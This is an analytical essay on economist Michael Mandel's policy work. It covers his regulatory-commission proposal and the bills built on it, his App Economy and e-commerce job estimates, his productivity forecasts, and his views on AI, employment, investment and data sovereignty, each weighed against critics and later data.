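In *Regulatory Improvement Commission* (2013), Mandel and Diana Carew, an economist at PPI, tried to explain how rules could do more harm together than separately. They described three mechanisms.

The first was the accumulation of rules, like pebbles in a stream. A developer of a mobile health app might have to satisfy privacy law, the FDA, the Federal Communications Commission and the agency that decides what Medicare pays for. Each requirement has a purpose, but together they may keep some apps from reaching the market. Rules can also interact. Safety standards favor heavier cars and fuel standards favor lighter ones, so a car that meets both costs more to design. Finally, overloaded managers can focus on the rules inspectors are likely to enforce and neglect more important rules or new products.

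Federal agencies normally weigh the costs and benefits of each major rule separately, and the White House adds up the results. Mandel and Carew objected that this total leaves out the extra cost of complying with several rules at once. Suppose two rules cost $10 million each, and complying with both adds another $10 million. The official total is $20 million, but the true cost is $30 million. If each rule brings $12 million in benefits, both pass when judged separately, even though together they cost $6 million more than their combined benefits of $24 million.

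The arithmetic is right, but the interaction cost is an assumption. Rules can also overlap in ways that save money, as when one set of records satisfies two agencies. Mandel and Carew had no estimate of the extra cost and admitted that the full effect was hard to quantify. They cited a study for the Small Business Administration that put the cost of all federal regulation at $1.7 trillion in 2008, but that figure covers only direct compliance, not interactions. The White House estimated that a decade of major rules brought at least $141 billion in annual benefits and cost at most $67 billion a year. Interactions would have to cost about $74 billion a year, more than the rules themselves, to cancel even the lowest net benefit implied by those estimates.

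Every president since Jimmy Carter had told agencies to review their old rules, with modest results. Mandel explained why in testimony to a Senate committee, published in *Toward a 21st Century Regulatory System* (Mandel 2015). Agencies want to justify their past decisions and cannot undo what Congress has ordered. Changing a rule takes as long as making one. Reviewers look at rules one at a time, so they miss the cumulative burden. He cited the economist Joseph Aldy's finding that only two of the 24 major rules issued by executive agencies in 2014 came from such reviews.

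Mandel's alternative was a temporary commission modeled on the one that closed military bases after the Cold War. Members of Congress had agreed that the country had too many bases, but each defended the one at home, so Congress let an independent body draw up a single list. In the 2013 version, the regulatory commission would work as follows:

1. Congress authorizes the commission and sets its goals, such as lower compliance costs, more innovation and continued protection of health and safety.
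2. The president appoints eight members, six of them in consultation with the leaders of both parties in Congress.
3. The public has 60 days to nominate rules for review.
4. The commission studies the nominations, using cost figures and expert testimony, and chooses 15 to 20 rules to change or remove.
5. Congress votes on the whole package within 45 days, without amendments.
6. If it passes, the president signs it into law. The commission has by then dissolved.

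The base-closing commission's lists could take effect unless Congress blocked them. Mandel and Carew thought Democrats would never accept that for regulation, so their proposal required Congress to vote in favor. They also kept environmental rules out of the first round, but still suggested reviewing car safety and workplace safety, along with veterans' claims and Pentagon purchasing.

The commission's design does not fit the problem very well. If the trouble comes from thousands of rules, removing 15 or 20 will barely reduce it. By their own count, the federal rulebook had grown from 71,224 pages in 1975 to 169,301 in 2011. Mandel told the senators that the commission was about "small steps to build trust," which is a reasonable political aim but implies that the first round would do little for growth.

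### What became of the bills

Senators Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, introduced the first bill in July 2013. Patrick Murphy, a Democrat, and Mick Mulvaney, a Republican, introduced an identical bill in the House in May 2014, and the Progressive Policy Institute (2014) announced that it was based on the institute's proposal. The legislation covered only rules at least ten years old, and the first version excluded any that agencies had since amended, according to LegiScan's *Regulatory Improvement Act of 2013* (2013). It therefore would not have covered the rules under the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the 2010 health care law, two of Mandel and Carew's main examples, for years.

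The 2013 Senate bill received a hearing and went no further. A new version in March 2015 had six sponsors from both parties and two hearings, but died when that Congress ended (LegiScan, *Regulatory Improvement Act of 2015*, 2015). A 2019 House bill never left committee. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, revived the idea in the *Cut Red Tape Act of 2022* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), which called for a commission of nine members, no more than five of them from one party. In December 2023, he proposed the commission again as an amendment to another bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). Mandel and Carew had subtitled their proposal "A Politically-Viable Approach," but ten years of bipartisan sponsorship had not produced a commission.

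Defenders of existing rules had opposed it from the start. One reply, the Economic Policy Institute's *Another Week, Another Ill-Considered Attempt To Undercut Regulations*, dismissed the page count as meaningless. Hundreds of those pages deal with chemicals such as polyvinyl chloride and cost nothing to a business that doesn't use them, and the Maine lobster industry doesn't need to read the rules on crane safety. This is a strong objection to the number, and it also limits the pebble argument, which depends on how many rules apply to the same company.

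Amit Narang of the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the commission's one-way mandate in *King-Blunt Bill on Regulations Would Give Big Industries Yet Another Tool* (2013). He wanted any such body to look for gaps in regulation as well. A few months earlier, a fertilizer facility in Texas had exploded and killed 15 people.

Sidney Shapiro, a law professor at Wake Forest University, gave the most detailed reply, at the September 2015 hearing on the bill. Shapiro (2015), in *Testimony of Sidney A. Shapiro*, doubted that nine commissioners could judge rules from across the government, and noted that the bill did not require them to consult the agency that had written a rule. He also thought agencies learned more from reviews they chose to do. A Government Accountability Office official had testified that these reviews led to changes more often than mandatory ones did.

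Shapiro then applied an argument much like Mandel's to the agencies. By 2000 an agency writing a rule could face as many as 110 procedural requirements, each of which someone had defended as reasonable. The workplace safety agency had spent nearly twenty years on a stricter standard for silica dust, which it expected to save almost 700 lives a year. If small burdens add up for companies, they add up for regulators too, and Mandel's plan would have addressed only the burdens on companies. Mandel himself told the senators that measuring an old rule's effects is slow and expensive, even for the agency in charge of it, and his plan's small temporary staff would have found it harder still.

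### Counting App Economy jobs

Mandel's consulting firm also became known for its work on the "App Economy," the jobs tied to making, maintaining and supporting mobile applications. The phrase had appeared on a BusinessWeek cover in 2009, over a story by his colleague Douglas MacMillan. Official statistics had no category for these jobs, since the iPhone was only two years old and government surveys change their job classifications slowly.

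In February 2012 Mandel published "Where the Jobs Are: The App Economy" through South Mountain Economics. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, commissioned the paper. He estimated that the App Economy supported about 466,000 American jobs, up from none in 2007.

He counted online help-wanted ads for computer and mathematical jobs that mentioned app-related terms such as iPhone or Android. He then estimated the number of jobs from the number of ads, using the relationship between ads and jobs in technical occupations. For each technical job, he assumed one more at the same employer, in fields such as sales or administration. Finally, he added one job elsewhere in the economy for every two jobs at these employers, to account for spending by app companies and their workers. The technical jobs therefore make up about a third of the total, or roughly 155,000.

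The method is quick and cheap, and it can pick up a new occupation years before official surveys do, but its later steps rely on assumed ratios. If every two technical jobs supported one colleague instead of two, the total would fall by a quarter, to about 350,000. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to employment, because companies may post the same vacancy twice or never fill it. Many of these programmers would have been writing other software if smartphones had not existed, so the App Economy's 466,000 jobs were not all a net addition to the country's total.

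Mandel has since repeated the exercise for Europe and for 17 other countries, including Canada and Vietnam, mostly through PPI. The estimates are probably most useful for comparing places or years, because an error in the ratio does not affect the ranking if it is the same everywhere.

### E-commerce and retail jobs

In "How Ecommerce Creates Jobs and Reduces Income Inequality," published by PPI in September 2017, Mandel disputed the common belief that online shopping was destroying jobs. He calculated that employment in e-commerce companies and fulfillment centers, the warehouses that pack online orders, had risen by about 400,000 since December 2007. Traditional retail had lost about 140,000 jobs over the same period. He also found that fulfillment centers paid 31% more on average than shops in the same area.

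Part of the argument was that statisticians count many people who pack online orders under warehousing rather than retail, so anyone who looks only at retail sees the job losses and misses the gains. Mandel also offered an explanation for why more efficient shopping should need more paid workers. Customers used to drive to the store, find the goods and carry them home without pay, and e-commerce companies now employ people to do much of that work. Mandel compares the change to the industrialization of the early twentieth century.

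Janelle Jones and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute reached a less favorable result in 2018, when they compared counties where Amazon had opened a fulfillment center with counties where it had not. Two years after an opening, warehouse employment in the county was about 30% higher, but total private employment had not grown. Either the new warehouse jobs replaced others nearby or they were too few to affect the total.

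Both findings can be true. Mandel added up national employment by industry, which shows where jobs grew but not what would have happened without e-commerce. Some of the warehouses presumably served ordinary stores, and many shops closed because of the recession that began in December 2007, not because of Amazon. Jones and Zipperer had a comparison group, so their study is better evidence on whether a county gains jobs by attracting a warehouse. It is weaker evidence about the whole country, because shops may close far from where the warehouse opens. Mandel's finding on pay is easier to defend than his claim of a net gain in jobs.

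### Funding and industry influence

The 2012 App Economy study is the clearest case of an interested party paying for Mandel's work, since TechNet's members stood to benefit from a large figure. His CV also lists a Kauffman Foundation grant for research on regulatory improvement and Sloan Foundation grants for measuring new industries and globalization. Google has included PPI on its public list of policy groups it supports, but support for the institute does not show that Google paid for any particular study. *How the FDA Impedes Innovation* carries no funding statement.

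Critics of the commission saw industry influence in the bill itself. Narang thought it would give big businesses another chance to weaken safety rules. The Economic Policy Institute asked who would employ the commission's staff, since the bill authorized no money for them, and whether the U.S. Chamber of Commerce might supply them. The question was fair because the 2013 bill allowed the commission to accept gifts and donated services, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported. The Chamber and the main lobbies for manufacturers and small business endorsed the 2015 version, according to Senator Angus King's *Regulatory Improvement Act of 2015* (2015).

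Shapiro expected companies to dominate the commission's public comments. He cited 39 rulemakings on toxic air pollution in which industry had contacted the Environmental Protection Agency an average of 84 times per rule, and public interest groups less than once.

The Progressive Policy Institute answered that the commission would deal only with obsolete rules and could not stop agencies from writing new ones. This addresses the fear of wholesale deregulation but not Shapiro's point, because companies with the most staff to submit nominations would still have the most say over which old rules counted as obsolete.

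## Productivity forecasts and AI, 2017–2026

*The Coming Productivity Boom* (Mandel and Swanson, 2017), Mandel's most detailed forecast of economic growth, was also commissioned by an industry group, the Technology CEO Council, which lobbies for the heads of companies such as Dell, Intel and IBM. Mandel wrote it with Bret Swanson, who runs a technology research firm. They were responding to Robert Gordon, who by then thought that computers had already delivered most of their benefits and that Americans should expect another 25 years of slow growth. Mandel and Swanson argued that most of the economy had hardly begun to use computers well.

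### Physical and digital industries

They divided the private sector into digital and physical industries according to what each produces. In digital industries, such as publishing, telecoms, finance and legal services, companies can easily supply their main product in digital form and deliver it over the internet. Physical industries are all the rest, including manufacturing, construction, farming, transport, shops, schools and hospitals. However, they counted computer manufacturing as digital, even though computers are physical objects. Its productivity has risen very quickly, so this choice widens the productivity gap between the two groups.

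Digital industries had about 25% of private-sector jobs and 30% of output, but made 70% of the investment in information technology. From 2000 to 2015 their output per worker grew by 2.7% a year, compared with 0.7% in physical industries. Over the fifteen years, output per worker rose by about 49% in digital industries and 11% in physical ones.

Mandel and Swanson thought the physical industries had lagged because their work is harder to digitize. A newspaper becomes a small file, but digitizing a jet engine or a city's traffic requires cheap sensors, fast wireless networks and software that can interpret images, and these had only recently become good enough. Their best example was shale drilling, where computer models of underground rock helped raise American oil production from 5 million to 9 million barrels a day in about five years. Jobs in oil and gas extraction and its support industries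 grew by 58% between 2003 and 2015, though high oil prices also paid for much of that drilling.

For the forecast, they used official accounts that divide each industry's growth among its sources. One source is information technology capital, meaning computers, communications equipment and software. Another is multifactor productivity, the growth left over once statisticians have accounted for all the labor and capital an industry uses. The table gives what physical industries contributed to annual GDP growth, in percentage points:

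| Source of growth | 1998–2004 | 2004–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology capital | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Multifactor productivity | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.56 |
| Total | 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.71 |

Mandel and Swanson assumed that physical industries could return to their performance of 1998–2004. That would raise annual GDP growth from 2% to 2.7% and make the economy 11% larger by 2031 than it would otherwise be, a gain of $2.7 trillion a year. They assumed the boom would begin in 2017, but admitted that nobody can judge the timing of such shifts until later. The official estimate of productivity growth for 1996, for instance, was originally 0.7% and is now 2.7%.

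The arithmetic is right, but the forecast depends on how one explains the slowdown. Nearly four-fifths of the 0.71 points is multifactor productivity, and Mandel and Swanson attributed all of it to information technology. But multifactor productivity is a residual, so it also includes the effects of the Great Recession, changes in management and errors in the data. The contribution of digital industries had also fallen, from 0.64 points to 0.24, and Mandel and Swanson accepted that this might just be a return to a normal pace after the early internet boom. They did not explain why shops and warehouses could not have had a similar one-time gain. Gordon thought shops and warehouses had, and cited the bar code as an invention that had stopped adding to productivity.

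*Digital Forces and the Other 70% of the US Economy* (2017), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, was sympathetic to the paper and recalled that Mandel had written about faster growth in the 1990s before it appeared in official statistics. But it doubted that immature technology was the whole reason for the delay. It argued that many manufacturers had spent the 2000s cutting costs by moving production abroad, and that hospitals and schools were very resistant to change.

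### Productivity since the forecast

Seven years later Mandel was still trying to explain weak productivity. The International Economy's *America's Productivity Disappointment* (2024) collected advice for the next president from more than two dozen policy experts. In his contribution, Mandel put American labor productivity growth at only 1.6% a year since 2019, with very large differences between industries:

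| Industry | Annual productivity growth since 2019 | Mandel and Swanson's 2017 group |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 5.2% | Digital |
| Retail trade | 3.6% | Physical |
| Agriculture | 0.5% | Physical |
| Utilities | 0.4% | Physical |
| Manufacturing | −0.1% | Mostly physical |
| Construction | −1.3% | Physical |

The forecast therefore came true in one large physical industry, retail, where companies had invested heavily in e-commerce warehouses. By 2024 Mandel grouped retail with information as a "leading-edge" sector. The label is reasonable, but if each physical industry is reclassified once it succeeds, the remaining ones will always look stagnant.

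The boom did not arrive elsewhere. In a March 2026 interview with Competition Policy International, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Policy Shifts From Innovation to Economic Payoff*, Mandel said that productivity growth in the physical sector had "slowed down to close to zero," below the 0.7% he had called a drought in 2017. GDP grew by about 2.5% a year between 2016 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so the headline forecast was not far off. But the acceleration was supposed to come from the physical industries, and by his own account it did not.

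Figures for the whole economy also give little sign of a lasting change. *The Coming AI Productivity Disappointment*, published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, cited official data showing that productivity grew about 1.5% a year both from 2007 to 2019 and from 2019 to 2024. Noahpinion's *A data-driven case for productivity optimism* cited a gain of 2.7% in the year to mid-2024, but said this left productivity only slightly above its old trend. Jason Furman, a former White House economist who also took part in the 2024 symposium, thought the strong growth of 2023 merely made up for a fall in 2022.

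In 2024 Mandel advised concentrating on the industries that lagged. He wanted the government to fund applied research that would turn new technology into products for small farmers, builders and manufacturers, such as an AI chatbot that helps farmers adapt to climate change. He also wanted officials to examine whether a few large companies were holding back innovation in these industries. By 2026 he went further, telling an interviewer that the country could not rely on private capital alone. He admired how Chinese provinces and cities compete to finance new industries, but acknowledged that this had produced overcapacity and uneven returns. In an April 2026 report, announced in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Governors and Mayors Must Step Up to Counter China's Local Tech Investment* (2026), he urged American states and cities to invest much more in advanced technology.

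### AI and jobs

In *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, Mandel (2025) responded to a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Mandel, who described himself as "pro-AI," called this highly unlikely and gave four reasons.

Mandel began with the failure of earlier forecasts that e-commerce would wipe out retail employment. Updating his 2017 study, he reported that retail sales jobs had fallen by 15–20%, while total employment in shops, fulfillment and local delivery had risen by 1 million between 2017 and 2024. But unlike legal memos or software, goods bought online still needed people to handle and deliver them.

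Mandel also thought Amodei's timetable was far too short. When a business uses AI to speed up one step, it runs into delays at the next, and it typically needs years to adopt a technology throughout its operations. A drug company that makes its marketing presentations faster still has to wait for its clinical trials. This is probably his strongest argument about companies as a whole, but it is less reassuring for the junior employees Amodei was talking about, who used to make the presentations.

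His third reason was that AI could create jobs in physical industries. Americans complain most about the cost of necessities such as housing, food and child care, and AI could help these sectors produce more and hire more people, including workers without degrees. Mandel was relying on the revival he had expected since 2017. This argument is also in some tension with the previous one, because if companies take years to adopt AI, the new jobs will also take years to arrive.

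Finally, he expected fewer skilled immigrants. Foreign-born workers had taken a third of the net new jobs for people with college degrees since 2019, so Donald Trump's restrictions on foreign students and educated immigrants could leave employers short of graduates. That shortage may well keep graduate unemployment low even if employers cut entry-level positions, so a low rate would not show how much work AI can replace.

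Fourteen months later, in *The Next Phase of the AI Revolution*, Mandel (2026) reported that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 was 7.1% in July 2026, down from an average of 8.3% in 2025. The software industry had added jobs over the past year, and the twelve-month average number of people in computer and mathematical occupations was at a record high. He wrote that AI had by then "clearly transformed the process of writing software," so slow adoption cannot explain why those jobs did not disappear. The figures fit better with his other argument, that cheaper production can increase demand for the people who do the work.

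In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found contrary evidence in payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Mandel's totals don't rule this out, because the count of computer workers includes people of every age, and the youth unemployment rate covers waiters and builders as well as new programmers. He was also comparing a single month with a yearly average.

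The broad figures so far support Mandel's view, while the narrower ones partly support the worry about entry-level jobs. The five years in Amodei's forecast run until 2030, and Mandel wrote only that fears of a jobs apocalypse had "dissipated for the moment." The near-zero productivity growth he reported in physical industries is consistent with slow adoption, but it does not yet show the expansion he was counting on there.

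### Investment Heroes

Mandel tracks the investment behind AI in Investment Heroes, PPI's annual ranking of companies by their U.S. investment. In *Investment Heroes 2025*, Mandel and Fung (2025) estimated that the top 25 companies invested $403 billion in the United States in 2024, 23% more than in 2023. Amazon led for the sixth year in a row with $63.6 billion, followed by Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. These four companies increased their investment by 66%, compared with 4.2% for the other 21, and accounted for about 87% of the total increase.

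Most multinationals do not publish their capital spending by country, so Mandel and his co-author, the PPI analyst Andrew Fung, have to estimate it. They start with the 200 largest companies in the Fortune 500, leaving out financial firms other than health insurers, and take each company's worldwide capital spending from its annual report. If the company publishes a figure for the United States, they use it. Otherwise they work from changes in the value of its American property and equipment, adding back depreciation. If the result is implausible, they assign a share of worldwide spending based on a measure such as the American share of assets, employees or revenue. For Microsoft they averaged its American shares of revenue and long-lived assets.

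The ranking gives a fair idea of which companies are investing most, but the estimates are rough, as Mandel and Fung acknowledge. Microsoft's fiscal 2024 ended in June, so its figure omits the second half of that calendar year's boom. The totals also leave out research and most software spending, although Mandel had complained in 2006 that official statistics ignored intangible investment. And when a company fills an American data center with imported servers, the ranking counts the full cost, including the servers, as American investment.

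Mandel and Fung also found that national investment in software and information processing equipment had reached 4.4% of GDP in the first half of 2025, the highest level since 2000, and had overtaken spending on housing. In 1997, a similar comparison with housing had led Mandel to warn of a high-tech recession. This time, in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, and Microsoft Lead $403 Billion Surge in U.S. Investment* (2025), he called the spending "a fundamental shift" in what companies invest in. Investment in industrial equipment had barely moved as a share of GDP, so the AI boom had not yet led to a wave of new factory machinery.

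Mandel and Fung published the next edition, *Investment Heroes 2026: Getting Big Things Done*, in September 2026, and The Hill reported that the AI buildout had pushed technology companies to the top of the ranking. In February, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) had put the four largest spenders' plans for 2026 at about $650 billion, and the companies have since raised those plans. That figure covers worldwide spending, so it is not comparable with PPI's total.

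Data centers employ few people once they are running, and many towns are asking what they gain from them. *Mandel in The Atlantic* (2026), the Progressive Policy Institute's excerpt of an article in that magazine, reports that Mandel expects the job gains to grow as data centers attract businesses that use AI, because companies that need instant decisions benefit from being close to the computers. The advantage is real but small, since a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, and few employers would choose a town to save that much time. The article gives self-driving cars as an example, but they make their most urgent decisions on board.

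### Proprietary data and AI sovereignty

In *The Next Phase of the AI Revolution*, Mandel also explains why AI has done so little for physical industries. Developers trained the first generation of AI models on web text, which was plentiful and easy to collect. Mandel called this the low-hanging fruit. He wrote that, outside coding, most executives are disappointed with the returns on their AI spending.

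To improve a factory or reduce the cost of health care, a model needs information that is not on the web. Some of it exists inside companies, but in different departments and formats. Much of the rest, including data on materials, manufacturing and patients, does not exist, and somebody will have to pay to collect it. Data on rare but important events is the most expensive, because a factory might run for months before a particular fault occurs, and a model cannot learn to prevent a fault that is missing from its training data.

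Mandel argues that a manufacturer will not spend heavily on collecting data if its AI supplier can use the same data to help a rival. He cited a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in which 56% of business owners and senior executives worried about this. He therefore thinks companies need "AI sovereignty", which means enough control over their data and AI systems to keep the value of what they collect.

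He admitted that the term is hard to define and described a range of arrangements. At the strict end, a company runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own hardware, so no data leaves the building. At the other end, it buys a cloud service with privacy protections from a supplier such as Amazon or Google, which also funds PPI. In between, companies such as Palantir and Nvidia sell software that connects a business to the AI model of its choice without exposing its data.

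This account of the problem is more specific than the one in *The Coming Productivity Boom*, where the main obstacles were sensors, networks and computing power. But control has a drawback that Mandel did not discuss. Each factory has few examples of rare faults, so a model trained on data from a hundred factories would have far more examples than a model trained on one. If every company keeps its data to itself, large companies will have the best models and small ones will have very little data to train theirs on. In 2024, the businesses Mandel most wanted AI to reach were small farmers, builders and manufacturers. Patents deal with a similar conflict by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing their inventions, but Mandel proposed no equivalent for data.

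### Regulation and risk

Mandel has said little in detail about AI regulation. In the 2024 symposium he wanted policymakers to act against anti-competitive behavior in fast-growing sectors but otherwise to be "judicious about regulation." In 2025 he accepted the need "to regulate as necessary." In August 2026 he wrote that he was not calling for "heavy-handed regulation or government control" and that he did not expect an AI bubble to burst. These positions follow from his older argument about regulatory accumulation. *The Coming Productivity Boom* had already recommended his Regulatory Improvement Commission to remove rules that kept new technology out of physical industries.

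His main evidence comes from Europe, which has regulated technology companies more strictly. Productivity in the European Union's information and communications sector grew only 1.5% a year from 2019 to 2023, far below the American rate for information. In the 2026 interview he said there was "no sign in the data" that layers of regulation had accelerated European productivity. That is a fair reply to anyone who promised that they would, but much weaker evidence that regulation caused the gap, because Europe had fewer large software companies to begin with, and the main obligations of its Digital Markets Act applied only from March 2024, after his figures end.

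The risks he discusses are mostly economic, such as lost jobs and leaked business data. In 2026 he mentioned fears of cyberattacks as open-weight models, many of them Chinese, caught up with the best closed ones, but he proposed no rule in response. In his two posts on AI, he does not discuss the risk that developers could lose control of their systems, which Amodei and others consider serious.

Some of PPI's more specific proposals on AI come from Mandel's colleagues. In June 2025 Fung, as sole author, published *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, which recommended a three-year pause on state AI regulation. Mandel did not mention state laws in his own post on AI and jobs that month.
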